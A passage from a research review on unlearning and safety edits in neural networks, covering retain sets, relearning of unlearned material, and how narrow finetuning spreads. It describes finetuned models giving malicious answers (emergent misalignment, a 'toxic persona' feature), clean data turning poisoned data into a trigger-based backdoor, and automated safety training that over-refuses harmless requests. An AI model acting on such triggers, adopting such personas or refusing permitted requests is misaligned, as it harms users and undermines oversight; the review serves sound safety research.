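|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent with rehearsal | 68.8 | 81.4 |
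| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 |
| NPO with rehearsal | 33.9 | 73.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 34.3 | 73.7 |

Rehearsal raised retention by at most 1.6 points. With NPO, both forms of rehearsal also reduced the intended forgetting by more than they improved retention, so much of the apparent benefit may come from weaker unlearning.

The content of the retain set is one possible reason. Suppose a linear unit with all its weights at zero learns to refuse requests, where an output of 1 means refuse and 0 means answer. The target request has two features, its topic (viruses) and its wording ("How can I make this spread faster?"). One harmless request shares only the topic, another shares only the wording, and a third has a separate feature of its own. Training to convergence on different mixtures gives these outputs:

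| Rehearsed with the target | Target | Same topic | Same wording | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unrelated request | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same topic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same topic and same wording | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Rehearsing the unrelated request changes nothing, because the edit never affected it. Rehearsing the request on the same topic fully protects it, but makes the refusal depend entirely on the wording, which doubles the edit's effect on the request that shares the wording. Rehearsing both of these related requests partly protects each of them and weakens the edit.

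A language model has hidden layers, so it could learn to refuse only when both features are present. The arithmetic still shows why the choice of neighbours matters, and why rehearsing examples close to the target can work against the edit.

### Which neighbours to rehearse

Early retain sets often consisted of general text. *Opt-Out*, a 2024 paper on removing knowledge of one person or thing, argued that general text may not help a model separate the target from related information. It instead collected facts about ten neighbours of each target, all of them people with popular Wikipedia pages that linked to the target's page and were linked from it.

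*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compared the two kinds of retain set. Replacing general Wikipedia text with facts about neighbours raised the score on neighbouring facts from 0.564 to 0.584 with ordinary rehearsal, and from 0.603 to 0.616 with a KL penalty. The forgetting score changed by less than 0.006 in both cases. The gains are in the direction forecast, but they are small.

Researchers don't agree on what makes an item a neighbour. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes direct neighbours, which are closely connected to the target, from indirect ones, which share an attribute with it, such as a profession. It also lists neighbours that resemble the target only in sentence structure.

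Chang and Lee (2025) introduced this last kind in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* If the forget set contains "When was J. K. Rowling born?", then "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is a neighbour because it has the same structure. To find such questions, they masked the names and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into the other. They divided this count by the length of the longer question and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. For example, "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two character changes, and the longer question has 17 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/17, or about 0.88.

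The tests covered real celebrities and fictitious authors from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark. Performance fell much more on questions with the target's structure than on questions about people in the same profession or people linked to the target. It fell further still on questions that shared both structure and subject with the target.

Rehearsing questions with the same structure as the target protected such questions best. It also protected the other neighbours at least as well as rehearsing them directly did. This supports rehearsal close to the target, but only if "close" includes similarity in the form of a request.

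Chang and Lee used short questions about people, and the structure of such a question largely determines the kind of answer. Unlearning a birth date may therefore lower the probability of dates in general after "When was". Structure may matter less for longer requests, but a retain set for an edit about viruses should probably still include requests from other fields with the same wording as the dangerous ones. If the set contains only harmless virology, the edit could impair the model's answers to those requests.

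Xu and colleagues left the contents of the retain set alone and changed how often training used each item. They ranked the items by the distance of their hidden representations from the forget set, and gave each a sampling weight of

1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / m).

Here m is the number of items that count as close, and β sets how strongly training favours them. In one of their settings, the closest 10% of items count as close and β is 3. The very closest items then appear almost four times as often as distant ones, but the closest 10% as a group make up only about 22% of the draws.

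They tested this with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on the same facts about well-known people:

| Algorithm | Sampling of retained items | Target facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Uniform | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO | Close items more often | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | Uniform | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | Close items more often | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Retention rose by about 6 points, with almost no change in forgetting. This is good evidence for the forecast, because the items and the method stayed the same and only the sampling changed. But the original model scored 87.6 on the neighbouring facts, so the new sampling recovered only about a quarter of the loss. When Xu and colleagues favoured close items too strongly, forgetting became weaker.

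### When rehearsal restores the target

The forgetting is weaker because rehearsal generalises too, and rehearsing the items closest to the target is most likely to restore it.

Cheng, Li and colleagues studied this in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), using an image classifier that sorts photographs into 20 broad groups. They wanted it to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish while still recognising four other kinds. Training on those other kinds strengthens the answer "fish", which the edit should remove for aquarium fish.

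They therefore divided the work into two stages. The first raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on everything outside the fish group at its original level. The second restores the other fish, using only weight changes that to a first approximation leave the first stage's results alone. Accuracy on new photographs was:

| Model | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
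| Original | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| First stage, protecting only unrelated images | 0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| First stage, protecting all retained images | 5.0% | 72.8% | 84.1% |
| Both stages | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

The paper's table gives the labels of the two middle rows the other way round, but its text supports the order here.

The second row is the most striking. Rehearsing unrelated images preserved unrelated images almost perfectly and did nothing for the other fish.

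The two-stage method did only moderately better than protecting everything at once, and it lost 3 points on unrelated images. The comparison here that was closest to uniform rehearsal already included the neighbours and worked fairly well.

The second stage also needed an extra constraint. At first, Cheng and colleagues held only the average loss on aquarium fish constant. The classifier began to recognise some aquarium fish again while its loss on others grew, which left the average unchanged. They then added a penalty for changes in the whole distribution of losses. The penalty lowered accuracy on aquarium fish from 14.3% to 2.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on the other fish from 87.0% to 78.2%.

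A classifier retrained without the photographs of aquarium fish still labelled 38% of them as fish. The edit therefore had to teach an artificial distinction as well as remove the photographs' effect, which probably made the conflict with the neighbours worse.

Their other test is closer to a safety edit. They trained a small language model to detect toxic sentences, but deliberately labelled all sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. They then tried to correct how the model classified the toxic ones without affecting harmless sentences about the same people. The two-stage method reduced the share of new toxic sentences that the model accepted as normal from 78% to 14%. The correction also spread to harmless sentences, reducing the share accepted from 95% to 86%, even though the training data included harmless sentences about the same people.

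Cheng and colleagues found that the method tolerated some mistakes about which items were neighbours. When they moved a random 20% of the other fish into the unrelated group, accuracy on the other fish fell by only about 1 point on new photographs and 4 points on the training photographs.

How a method combines rehearsal with forgetting may matter even more than what it rehearses. Suppose the weight change for forgetting is (−2, 2) and the one for retention is (1, 0). Adding them gives (−1, 2), which still works against retention. If the method first removes the part of the forgetting change that opposes retention, leaving (0, 2), the sum is (1, 2), which helps both.

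*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) tested this idea on hazardous biology knowledge. When training added the two losses together, the model kept 44.6% of its original MMLU performance. With PCGrad, an existing method that removes conflicting parts of gradients, it kept 94.0%, and with the paper's own method it kept 96.0%, with comparable forgetting. These MMLU figures don't show how much harmless biology knowledge the model retained.

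### Training on a model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning is a partial counterpart to pseudo-rehearsal. The model generates its own answers to the prompts of a new task, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Supervised finetuning instead trains the model on answers from another source.

Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised finetuning when both reached similar performance on the new task. How much a model forgot depended on the KL divergence between the new and original models, measured on the new task. A task has many solutions, and reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the original model.

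Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.6. Two finetuned versions of it can both always be right and still differ in how far they have moved from the original. Raising the correct answers in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, produces a divergence of 0.92 from the original, while finetuning the model to give only the second answer produces a divergence of 2.30.

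Reinforcement learning bears only a limited resemblance to pseudo-rehearsal. In both, the training targets come from the network itself, which keeps the changes small. But Robins recorded the network's outputs for inputs unrelated to the new item, to preserve the old function. Reinforcement learning uses prompts from the new task and selects outputs that differ from the model's average behaviour in the desired direction. It rehearses old material only if the developer adds prompts for it. Its advantage therefore supports the forecast about the size of the change more directly than the one about rehearsal. The KL penalty on a retain set is closer to what Robins did.

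The advantage may also be small for safety edits that require a large change. If a model refuses a request only once in a thousand attempts, training it to refuse every time produces a divergence of at least 6.9, whichever method the developer uses. Reinforcement learning would also produce few refusals to reward. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by first finetuning the model on refusals.

Their comparison also contains evidence against a general advantage for reinforcement learning. RULE, an earlier reinforcement learning method, reached about the same level of forgetting as NPO, which doesn't train on newly generated answers. On neighbouring facts, RULE scored 61.4 with PPO and 71.9 with GRPO, while NPO scored 72.1.

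### When clean data strengthen harmful data

If rehearsal works by dilution, with each harmless example offsetting part of the target set's effect, then mixing clean data into harmful training data should always weaken the harm.

Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found a counterexample in small models. Adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that had little effect alone could create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

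The example of the refusal unit suggests one way this could happen. Here the first feature stands for an ordinary request, the second for a trigger, and an output of 1 for the harmful behaviour. Training only on the poisoned example, which has both features, gives each a weight of 0.5. Adding the ordinary request with a harmless answer lowers the first weight to 0 and raises the second to 1, so the trigger alone produces the full effect. This doesn't explain why the poisoned data had so little effect on its own, and the models Clarke and colleagues used may have learned the backdoor differently.

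The result rules out the claim that mixing always dilutes, but it is consistent with the forecast that rehearsal protects the material a network rehearses. Contrasting examples show a network where a lesson doesn't apply, as the gibbons and orangutans did in the chimpanzee example. That makes a well-chosen refusal more precise, but it can do the same for a harmful behaviour. A developer who then tests the model only on clean requests would find that it behaves normally.

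## Relearning tests of what an edit leaves behind

A network that no longer gives the right answer may still hold the information in its weights. To find out, researchers retrain the network on some of the old answers and measure how quickly they return, and whether answers left out of the retraining return too. The results matter to developers because superficial collateral damage takes little retraining to repair, but dangerous knowledge that an edit has only hidden may come back.

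### Savings in the arithmetic network

In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus studied human memory by measuring savings, the reduction in repetitions needed to relearn something. If a list takes 20 repetitions to learn and later 8 to relearn, the savings are 12 repetitions, or 60%. A fair test also needs new material of equal difficulty for comparison, because practice can make a learner faster at learning any material of that kind.

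*Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports this test on McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. The network trained on the ones sums, then on the twos, and then on the ones together with the threes, which it had never seen. It got 12.5% of the ones right when retraining began, 86.3% after three passes through the sums, and 97.5% after five.

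These figures alone don't demonstrate savings, because the network did about equally well on the new threes during the first five passes. Over the first 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network that was trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily. Much of the rapid improvement therefore probably came from what the ones and threes have in common, and a smaller part from surviving memory of the ones.

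The same paper describes a larger network that pronounced 2,897 written words. Twenty rounds of training on "pint" increased its error on "tint", and two rounds on "tint" brought the error below its original level.

Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that interference was less of a problem than McCloskey and Cohen had suggested, but warned that a few small simulations could not settle the question. In 1999, French cautioned that later work had also found deeper forgetting.

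### Recovery of items that were not retrained

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that relearning some items can restore others. They trained a network on 100 random pairs of binary patterns, disrupted what it had learned by training it on five new pairs, and then retrained it on some of the original 100. At first, the pairs they left out improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when they retrained only 10. Because the pairs were random, the improvement could not have come from a rule they shared.

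This happens because all the pairs depend on the same weights. Correcting the errors on some pairs pushes these weights back towards their old values, which helps the other pairs too.

Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a linear unit with random noise added to its weights. If the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, retraining one item improves another by about a quarter as much as retraining that other item directly. These small contributions add up. If 50 of 100 items are retrained, an item left out initially improves by

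(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

times as much as a retrained one. With 10 retrained items, the same formula gives 0.77. The effect fades as retraining continues. It is also much smaller between two items whose inputs average zero, because random patterns of that kind are nearly perpendicular in a large network.

In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) damaged a similar network and then taught it five unrelated new pairs, without retraining any of the old ones. After one pass, performance on the old pairs had improved in 65.3% of 380 runs if the damage was random, and in 63.4% if it came from learning other pairs. With random damage, most runs were still better after 50 passes than at the start of the new training. With damage from learning, fewer than half were better after the fifth pass. This difference matters for unlearning, which also damages a network by training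 it.

### Stone and Jupp's proof

In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) proved that such recovery is expected in a linear network that has learned a set of associations, been randomly damaged and then relearned some of them.

The simplest case has two inputs, one output and two associations, A and B. The network's two weights are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The points that give the right output for A form a straight line. B has its own line, and the network gets both right only where the lines cross. If the input for A has length 1, the squared error on A is the squared distance from the network's point to A's line.

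Random damage moves the weights from the crossing to a random point on a circle around it. Relearning B then moves them by the shortest route to B's line, which may bring them closer to A's line or further from it.

For example, let the crossing be at (0, 0), the input for A be (1, 0) and the input for B be (0.8, 0.6). Damage of length 1 then has these effects:

| Damage to the weights | Squared error on A before relearning B | Squared error on A after relearning B |
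|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.23 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average over all directions | 0.50 | 0.18 |

On average, relearning B improves performance on A, although it worsens it for some directions of damage. Stone and Jupp put the probability of improvement at 0.68 when the inputs and the damage are chosen at random.

In a network with n weights, relearning n₂ associations removes the part of the damage that lies in the n₂ directions their inputs span. Random damage spreads evenly over all n directions, so this part is n₂/n of the total on average. Stone and Jupp scale the inputs and the damage so that the squared error on each item averages 1 after the damage, which makes the expected recovery for an item that was not relearned n₂/n as well. With 90 relearned items, the expected recovery is 0.90 in a network with 100 weights and 0.09 in one with 1,000.

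Spare capacity therefore shrinks the effect. But if the number of items grows in proportion to the network's size, the probability of at least some recovery approaches 1.

### From random damage to directed edits

The proof assumes that the damage has no preferred direction, whereas an unlearning method chooses its direction deliberately. The two-weight example shows that this can make recovery either stronger or weaker. Let A be the target and B a retained item:

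- Damage of (1, 0) lies along the target's own input, as it would after simple gradient ascent on A. Relearning B removes 87% of the error on A, compared with 64% for random damage.
- Damage of (−0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to the input for B. It never disturbed B, so further training on B has nothing to correct and A does not recover.

In a linear network, then, training on retained material can reverse an edit only if the edit also damaged that material. This claim goes beyond what Stone and Jupp proved, and it may not hold in a network with hidden layers.

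The other difficulty is spare capacity, because a language model has billions of weights and n₂/n would be tiny for any ordinary finetuning set. But the formula also assumes that inputs point evenly in all directions. Representations in language models overlap much more than that, so they may behave more like Hinton and Plaut's strings of zeros and ones, in which case the formula understates the recovery.

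### Unlearned photographs that return

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by the connectionist researcher Michael Mozer, reports the clearest modern test. The team trained image classifiers and then tried to make them forget 500 photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual photographs because a model recognises typical aeroplanes even if it has never trained on those pictures.

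Several existing unlearning methods left accuracy on the forgotten photographs at around 50%, close to that of a model retrained from scratch without them. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on retained photographs only. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy hardly changed. The unlearned models must have kept information about the photographs that the retrained model never had.

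The retrained model is a stricter control than the threes in the arithmetic experiment, because it separates surviving memory from ordinary generalisation. Only recovery beyond the retrained model's score is evidence of incomplete unlearning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as numerical relations between entities. It also derives a formula for the recovery in a linear approximation.

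The linear argument about collateral damage doesn't explain the aeroplane result well. Several of the methods rehearsed the retained photographs during unlearning, so further training should have had little to correct. Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained photographs with new ones of the same kind. This suggests that recovery depends partly on examples the model originally learned alongside the target.

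Models whose weights ended up further from their original values resisted relearning better. The researchers therefore developed methods to increase this distance, for example by adding random noise to all the weights and then repairing the model on retained data. These methods were much more resistant than the existing ones, but the most resistant also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also uses noise, combined with shrinking the weights, to slow relearning.

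This puts locality and permanence in conflict. The forecast about the size of the change is that small edits disturb less, but they also leave the model close to its original weights, where the target may be easy to recover. A high locality score could partly mean that the edit removed very little.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that, in language models, harmless further training restores forgotten material more readily when it resembles that material in sentence structure than when it shares only the topic. The paper proposes paraphrasing the forget set so that unlearning does not depend on particular wording. Chang and Lee found that collateral damage also follows sentence structure more than topic.

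These language-model results are harder to interpret than those on photographs, because retraining a large model without the target is usually too expensive and a language model can sometimes infer a fact it never saw. A developer should still repeat the unlearning tests after each later round of training, since routine finetuning could accidentally restore the target.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

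In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that relearning can be fast at one stage of training and slow at a later one. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with four levels of grammatical rules, then trained them further on text that used only half the rules.

The models soon stopped using the missing rules almost entirely. Internally, they still treated missing rules as equivalent to retained rules with the same meaning, and this broke down only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

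The researchers measured savings by retraining a model on the full language from different points in the finetuning and comparing it with a new network. When retraining began soon after the model had stopped using the missing rules, it relearned those at the upper three levels much faster than the new network learned them. This advantage shrank as finetuning went on. From the latest starting point, the model relearned only the top-level rules faster than the new network and took longer to relearn the others. This is a modern example of the deeper forgetting French described, although it comes from a single run.

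However, slow relearning does not prove that the information is gone. Relearning had already begun to slow while a simple classifier could still read the meaning of the missing rules from the model's activations almost perfectly. The model had come to assign lower and lower probability to those rules appearing, and training had to reverse this first. An unlearning method can therefore slow relearning by suppressing an answer more strongly, without removing more of the knowledge behind it.

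The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Tripling it made suppression about three times faster and the loss of representations about nine times faster. This would be expected if a consistent push on the weights causes the suppression and accumulated random noise causes the loss. A consistent push moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while noise moves them in proportion to only the square root of that number.

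Shrinking the weights during finetuning sped up the loss when the shrinkage was strong enough, while pulling them back towards their original values delayed or prevented it. Both results fit Siddiqui and colleagues' finding about distance. But random drift doesn't target specific knowledge, so by the time it erased dangerous knowledge, it would probably also have erased other knowledge that the developer did not rehearse.

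Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then finetuned only on English. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, it recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data, but after that its ability to relearn dropped significantly. The finetuning in these experiments only left material out, whereas unlearning trains the model directly against its target, so the timing may differ.

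### Original facts beneath an edit

Model editing leaves recoverable information too. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern of weights shared by many edits. They used one group of false edits to learn a mask that sets a fixed selection of weights in an edited layer to zero, then tested it on edits to other facts. The table shows how often the model gave the original answer a higher probability than the edited one.

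| Method | Model | After the edit | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 0.2% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 7.2% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 70% |

The masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. The masks had not been trained on the test facts, so the original answers had probably survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them, largely through the excess attention that edited models give to the edited subject.

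The percentages somewhat overstate how completely the mask restored the model, because they include every case in which the old answer was more probable than the new one. The masked model's most probable answer matched the original model's in 60 to 78% of cases. The test edits also covered the same ten types of fact as the training edits, so the mask may have learned to favour answers that are common for those types.

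The mask could also help protect a model against unwanted edits. When the researchers kept it active during new ROME edits, the share that succeeded fell from 98% to 38%. The study's findings also mean that changing an answer with ROME or MEMIT is not a reliable way for developers to delete dangerous information. The study did not cover AlphaEdit or methods designed for unlearning.

### Entanglement and what survives

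Unlearning may only suppress some facts, which could then resurface. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) asked whether the likelihood of this depends on how closely a fact is connected to others. They tested four models on the Harry Potter books and on US senators. They estimated this entanglement from how often people, places and other entities appear together in the source texts, which is only an indirect measure of overlap inside the model.

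Before unlearning, the models recalled the more connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with WHP, which trains the model to replace specific answers with generic ones, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After unlearning with gradient ascent and a KL penalty on retained material, the correlations were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the models tended to recall the more connected facts less often than the less connected ones.

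Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by the interference that McCloskey and Cohen described. Connected facts share weights, so gradient ascent on each one also damages the others. On this view, WHP changes the answers but leaves most of the underlying associations in place. This fits how leaks accumulate, since changes that push in the same direction add up.

To test for causation, the researchers reworded questions to raise or lower their entanglement scores. After WHP, raising low scores increased the share of correct answers from 11% to 69%, and lowering high scores reduced it from 74% to 12%. After gradient ascent, raising low scores reduced the share from 13% to 4%, and lowering high scores increased it from 37% to 62%.

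These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Rewording a question changes its clues but not how the model stores the fact. The starting figures for gradient ascent also conflict with the reported reversal. Before any rewording, the model answered 37% of the highly connected questions correctly and 13% of the weakly connected ones, although the negative correlation implies the opposite order.

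The measure may still help a developer decide what to test. The best classifier predicted correct recall with an AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), using entanglement scores, the unlearning method, model size, and the subject and phrasing of the question. The predictions carried over only partly from one subject to the other, so a developer would need to check them again for a new subject such as virology.

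## Experiments in which narrow training changes broad behaviour

A safety edit can change a model's behaviour on tasks whose topics are unrelated to the edit's target. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that deliberately trained models to behave badly in one narrow way. Safety edits use the same kind of training with better answers, so these experiments also indicate how far the effects of training good behaviour might spread.

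### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

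In the most informative control, the code was nearly the same, but users requested it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so neither the topic nor the code itself can explain the spread.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They paired 6,000 questions in each with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any subject made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though the model had no bad examples to copy.

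Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This doesn't fit the prediction that edits do more harm the more they contradict existing knowledge. But models trained on obviously wrong answers gave absurd replies more often, and the researchers did not count those as misaligned.

A control model finetuned on correct answers can also become misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. Even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most down-voted ones caused more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same model outputs are scored with a different judge or threshold.

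### Tasks, topics and types of refusal

Most of these experiments varied the training topic, but Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) also varied the task in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained a model on bad answers for one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve combinations.

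Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. Task similarity also mattered more than topic similarity in a small model trained on artificial data, where the researchers could vary the two separately. A developer who tested only requests on the target's topic would therefore miss much of the spread. Chang and Lee similarly found that unlearning did more damage to questions with the target's structure than to questions on related subjects.

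Some tasks leave less room for a harmful answer. A model can easily give bad advice about a risky investment, but it is harder to summarise a passage of mathematics harmfully without writing nonsense, so a low rate of harmful summaries doesn't prove that the training left summarising unchanged.

In the artificial data, misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had learned well. The new answers in such a task contradict more of what the model knows, which fits the forecast that contradiction increases spread. But a well-learned task may also use more of the same weights across topics, which could explain the result too.

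Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether removing one type of refusal affects others. They used NPO to stop a model refusing requests about either cybersecurity or public safety. The table shows the percentage of requests that Mistral 7B refused. The last column shows the results when training also included a retain set of refusals from the other categories and some harmless examples.

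| Requests | Before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Public safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 |

Removing safety refusals reduced cybersecurity refusals even more than safety refusals, while the MMLU score fell by only about a point. Rehearsal fully restored the cybersecurity refusals but only some of the others. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing safety refusals also cut refusals of harmless requests from 51.5% to 10.5%, which a developer would welcome.

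Before the edits, Mushtaq and colleagues compared the categories' representations in an early layer of Mistral. Cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety, while safety overlapped with every other category, and the damage from the edits followed the same pattern. This supports using overlap between representations to predict the damage from an edit, but the evidence is limited to two edits and a visual comparison.

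### Good behaviour and excess refusals

Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. Wang and colleagues took the model they had misaligned with insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The unrelated health examples therefore reduced the broad misalignment more than they reduced the insecure coding.

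Askin and colleagues found that good examples of almost any task on any topic reversed the misalignment, so good behaviour seems to spread more widely than bad. But these models had behaved well before the harmful training, so their rapid recovery may be due to savings, the faster relearning of something learned before. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that realignment can also look faster than it is. A handful of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment, but most of the apparent effect came from a difference in response length.

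Training against an existing fault is a better test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, one at a time, in models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The best methods also reduced the targeted fault on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

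The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following. They did not measure how reducing one fault in these small models affected the other nine, and they note that a new fault could have appeared without changing the score.

They did measure such effects in two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, using a somewhat different list of ten faults. Of the trained versions they scored, 116 of 340 for GLM and 141 of 227 for Qwen improved on all ten. Willingness to help with harmful tasks got worse most often, in 135 GLM versions and 51 Qwen versions, but the changes were usually small. Across both models, only two versions became significantly worse on any fault. Because the agents were trying to reduce all ten faults together, this shows that the improvements are compatible, but it doesn't show that training against one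 fault leaves the others unchanged.

The main side effect was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for the 32B model and 84 of the 90 for the 72B model. On a scale from 1 to 10, the untrained 32B model scored 1.01 for over-refusal, the best accepted version 1.05 and the highest-scoring rejected version 1.87. That rejected version improved more than the accepted one on nine of the ten faults. For sycophancy, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17% for the accepted version.

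In a separate test on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, the agents tried to improve the score on one benchmark at a time. On HarmBench, the methods rejected for over-refusal closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29%. In the most extreme case across these tests, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The best accepted methods hardly changed the average score on other refusal benchmarks. An edit can therefore spread to harmless requests and still fail to reach other harmful ones.

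The penguin simulation suggested that a model would over-refuse if it could not separate the target requests from similar harmless ones. These results fit that extrapolation, but they don't show that overlap is the cause. The agents were searching for high scores, and refusing more is an easy way to raise a safety score, so the search itself could also have led to over-refusal.

### Interference and generalisation as explanations

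Emergent misalignment could be a form of interference. Training on bad medical advice would move the weights along a direction that the model also uses for other answers. The training should then change other answers to the extent that they use the same direction, even when their topics are unrelated to medicine.

The spread could also be ordinary generalisation. "Give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers only about medicine", and it fits the training examples equally well. If so, the amount of spread should depend on which rules fit the examples, and adding examples of good answers on other topics should reduce it.

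These explanations are hard to separate because the same calculation can produce both patterns. Suppose a linear unit with all its weights at zero learns when to give a harmful answer, where an output of 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. Every request activates a shared feature at strength 2 and a feature for its own topic at strength 1. After training to convergence, the unit gives these outputs for a topic that was not in its training:

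| Training data | Output on a new topic |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers on one topic | 0.80 |
| Harmful answers on four topics | 0.94 |
| Harmful answers on one topic, good answers on one other | 0.44 |
| Harmful answers on one topic, good answers on three others | 0.24 |

The unit's outputs depend only on overlap, although it behaves as if it had inferred a general rule from varied examples. Hinton and colleagues likewise treated generalisation and interference as one effect that can be useful or harmful.

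There is good evidence that some shared internal directions affect misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models made them less misaligned.

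Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthens the villainous ones because they make those answers more probable. On this view, the shared direction is how the model represents the general rule, so the two explanations are compatible.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features are weaker in misaligned models, and that strengthening them can restore good behaviour.

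*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code respond differently from base models asked to play toxic characters. This challenges the idea that the trained models simply adopt a villainous character.

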